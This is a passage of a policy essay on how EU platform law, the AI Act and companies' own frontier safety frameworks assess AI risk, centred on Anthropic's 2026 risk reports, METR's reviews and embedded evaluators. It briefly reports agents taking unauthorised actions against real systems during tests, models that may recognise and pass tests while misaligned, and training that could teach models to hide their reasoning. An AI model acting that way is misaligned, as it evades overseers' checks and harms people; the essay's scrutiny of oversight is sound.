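The two laws overlap when a platform builds a general-purpose model into its own service, as X has done with Grok and Google has done with AI answers in its search engine. Under Recital 118 of the EU AI Act, the DSA's risk rules apply to a model in a designated service, and regulators should presume that the company has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The presumption lapses if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model. A recital guides interpretation but is not binding in the way an article is.

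The idea is to save a company from assessing the same thing twice. Hacker and colleagues accept it only if the DSA assessment explicitly covers how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse. For example, a model may produce a biased answer that a recommender system then shows to millions of people. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok's production of sexualised images on X as the kind of harm that separate assessments miss.

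The weaknesses of the DSA reports make this a practical problem. If a report like X's in 2026, which said little about Grok's part in such images, can stand in for an AI Act assessment, AI oversight will have the same gaps. The exception may not help much, because someone has to identify the missing risk, and the company that did the poor assessment is best placed to do so. The presumption covers only models inside designated services, so a company that also sells the same model to other businesses should still have to assess it under the AI Act for that use.

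### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox as very large online platforms. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

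OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature by October 2025, and the figure later rose to 159.1 million. These numbers were not in doubt, but the legal question was whether a chatbot counts as a search engine, which the DSA defines as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it should, even though it composes an answer instead of returning a list of links. In *Between Search and Platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) called ChatGPT a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, because it also stores what users type and the customised chatbots they make. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" but classified it as a search engine.

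Whether the designation covers ordinary chat is therefore disputed, since ChatGPT does not search the web in many conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the designation covers the search function and does not appear to separate out ChatGPT's other functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. But they also see a case for including chat, because Article 34 requires a company to assess its service's "related systems".

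An assessment limited to ChatGPT's search function would look at which news sites it cites or whether it gives the right polling date. It could miss a teenager's months of conversation about self-harm if the chatbot never looked anything up. The DSA lists effects on minors and mental well-being among its risks, so leaving out chat would exclude much of what an assessment of a chatbot ought to cover.

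The new duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's risk assessment must cover ChatGPT's advertising, which the company recently introduced in Europe. Vetted researchers will also be able to request internal data, an option the Code of Practice does not offer.

The public will probably wait longer. If OpenAI's auditor takes a full year from the start of the duties, and OpenAI then uses the three months that Article 42(4) allows, the first risk report will be due around the beginning of April 2028. The first group of platforms had the same 15-month gap, from August 2023 to November 2024. OpenAI may publish earlier, but if it uses all the time available, the report could describe models it has already replaced.

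### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

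Other countries may not make up for weak enforcement in Brussels. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that of these, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. It also reports the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile.

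Incidents during testing raise a harder question about the Commission's powers. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests of their abilities. The institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs.

It is unclear whether the act covers such tests. The media research centre CMPF notes that the act's definition of a general-purpose model exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that a model still being tested falls outside the act. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code asks signatories to manage risks both before and after release. If the exemption prevails, the Commission could struggle to act on harm that a model causes before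 it goes on the market.

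## AI companies' own safety frameworks and risk reports

Much of the public information about the dangers of leading AI models comes from documents that the companies publish under their own frontier safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published a framework by May 2025.

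### How a framework works

A company first decides which capabilities would be dangerous enough to need extra protection. Most frameworks focus on catastrophes, such as an attack with biological weapons, a large-scale cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI system. For each, the company sets a threshold, such as a model being able to give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a weapon. The company tests new models against the threshold and promises specific safeguards for any model that reaches it, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Some companies also publish a risk report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

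An AI company that drafts its own safety framework writes the standard as well as the assessment. It can choose the risks, the thresholds and how much risk it will accept. The DSA gives platforms a lot of freedom in scoring risks, but it fixes the four categories, so TikTok could not have left out elections. Homewood and colleagues note that some AI companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have released. If enough companies did this, the least careful could set the level for the rest. The Code of Practice limits companies' freedom somewhat by naming four risks, though signatories still choose their own risk tiers.

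### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and describes the period up to 15 July. It covers misalignment (an AI acting on aims its developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

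METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. A model that could do little damage even if it tried is low-risk whatever its aims, but this reason for confidence will no longer hold as models become more capable.

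The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The rating is weak evidence of safety if a more dangerous model would have received the same one.

Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four supporting claims have weaker conclusions, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained its current models, and its tests of their alignment.

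Several modest reasons to think a model is safe can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would pass a test one time in four, while an aligned model would always pass. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls to 20 percent. A second, independent test of the same quality would lower it to about 6 percent. But if misaligned models pass the first test because they recognise that they are being tested, they will probably pass the second too, and the chance stays near 20 percent. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

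### The platforms' failings, applied to Anthropic

METR did not set out to compare Anthropic with TikTok or X, but the complaints about the DSA reports make a useful checklist.

Anthropic's ratings are easier to trace than the platforms' were, because a reader who doubts a "low" rating can look for the numbered claim that fails. But the claims are still verbal, and nobody can say exactly what would turn "somewhat unlikely" into "unlikely". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise across the industry for anyone to verify or disprove.

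Anthropic did much better than the platforms on product design, because it wrote about its own models and mistakes while the platforms dwelt on their users. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out several disclosures. Anthropic had let its grading of models during training affect their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. None of the DSA reports that reviewers described contains admissions like these.

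The evidence that safeguards work is more mixed. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors, which The Next Web counted at 133 million. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The company published its first risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. A platform makes the same kind of mistake if it lists a control without checking whether it works, although Anthropic later found and published the fault.

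AI companies' reports also contain weak numbers. In its February report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help show that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If only 15 people answered such a survey and all said no, as many as 18 percent of all staff could still say yes, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

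The two cases differ most in outside consultation. The platforms did not consult the DSA coalition on their first assessments, while Anthropic gave METR its internal report and let it publish harsh criticism. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but this is not an outside view because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

### What access to private material changed

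The October reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples the company had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public text could have questioned the report's argument, but without knowing about the examples.

The section on automated research shows how a public statement can be accurate and still mislead. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of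 Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. At that rate, a year of research would take about 6.1 months, compared with 6 months at a factor of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers of the DSA reports could not raise this sort of disagreement because they had neither the thresholds nor the internal data.

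For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of most DSA reports did not get even that much information about what was withheld. Still, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

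### When a company changes its own rules

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin later included this change in a list of criticisms, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin also objected to Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework", which he called weaker and said has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

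Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued more broadly that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. As evidence of good faith, he pointed to decisions that had downsides for the company, such as strong biological safeguards and support for state AI laws.

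If Amodei is right about influence, a company that pauses alone loses some of it and may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes a disadvantage gives outsiders little assurance. Anthropic has still slowed down by choice since dropping the commitment. Cotra reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Under their frameworks, nobody outside the companies could have required this.

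X and Meta also weakened protections after writing their first DSA reports, but they could not change the DSA, and the Commission could still ask whether the remaining measures were adequate. Anthropic, however, can change the standards it assesses itself against. Between its February and August reports, it updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. It described these changes near the beginning of the August report, which is more open than quietly altering a safeguard. Readers comparing the two reports still have to check whether a rating changed because the models did or because the threshold did.

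### Would compliance reviews help?

Homewood and colleagues propose compliance reviews, in which an outside body checks whether an AI company follows its own framework. An adequacy review would instead assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

In their most modest proposal, one of the Big Four accounting firms would read public documents and organisation charts, and the company would only acknowledge that a review had taken place. A comprehensive review would add experts in the relevant risks and give reviewers access to technical systems and internal records. The company would publish a summary every year and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. The scholars expect a review to make staff more careful, and think employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

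They mention the DSA in their note on terminology, where they generally reserve "audit" for checks of legal duties and use "review" for voluntary ones. They do not use the DSA's audit results there to test their proposal, though the first audits had been public for only a few months when they wrote. Those results count against the modest version of the proposal, because even the published audits contained little about the auditors' methods, and a bare acknowledgement that a review happened would be even less useful. Pornhub refused to change its age checks despite two unfavourable audits, so the proposal to delay a company's actions could matter more than the choice of auditor.

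Even a comprehensive compliance review would measure an AI company only against the company's own framework, whereas a DSA auditor measures a platform against the law. Once Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause, a compliance reviewer could no longer fault it for failing to pause. A vague framework would also be easier to satisfy than a precise one. An adequacy review could catch both problems, but the reviewer would need a standard from outside the company.

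Reviews also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce the danger by logging which files reviewers open or by keeping sensitive documents in supervised rooms. The risks justify controlling reviewers' access, but they give companies little excuse to refuse it altogether.

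### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic went further in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors, but that it can let outsiders study the material and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that the company can't veto what METR publishes.

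OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to provide employee-level access. He thinks the agreements fall short of that promise, though they may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

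| Arrangement | What the assessor sees | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
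| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, even though that review had the weakest formal protection. It redacted far more in November, when METR had much greater access. More access can therefore make an assessor's conclusions better informed while leaving the public less evidence to check. The DSA addresses this by giving regulators the unredacted report and the company's reasons for each redaction. For the embedded assessments, the public has to rely mostly on what the assessors are allowed to say about the redactions.

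*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have the backing of a regulator.

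Social ties have evidently not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In published work, its reviewers have called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, caught a miscounted survey answer and questioned whether the company had already crossed a threshold. This doesn't show what a more distant reviewer would have found. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR has less power than a DSA auditor, whose work at least has a legal basis.

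### Tests that outsiders can run

Outsiders can often test AI models themselves, which is the best reason to expect more from AI self-assessment. METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's original February report. It agreed partly because its own evaluations indicated that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do research in key areas. Campaigners who set up test accounts on YouTube still cannot test how a different recommender system would have affected an election.

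This advantage may be shrinking. The blog commentary on the August report notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

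Tests of a model's aims are less reliable than tests of its abilities. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She wants outside investigators to spend less effort on verifying the companies' current claims and more on producing new evidence, and to publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the investigators too, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly investigator without being criticized for it.
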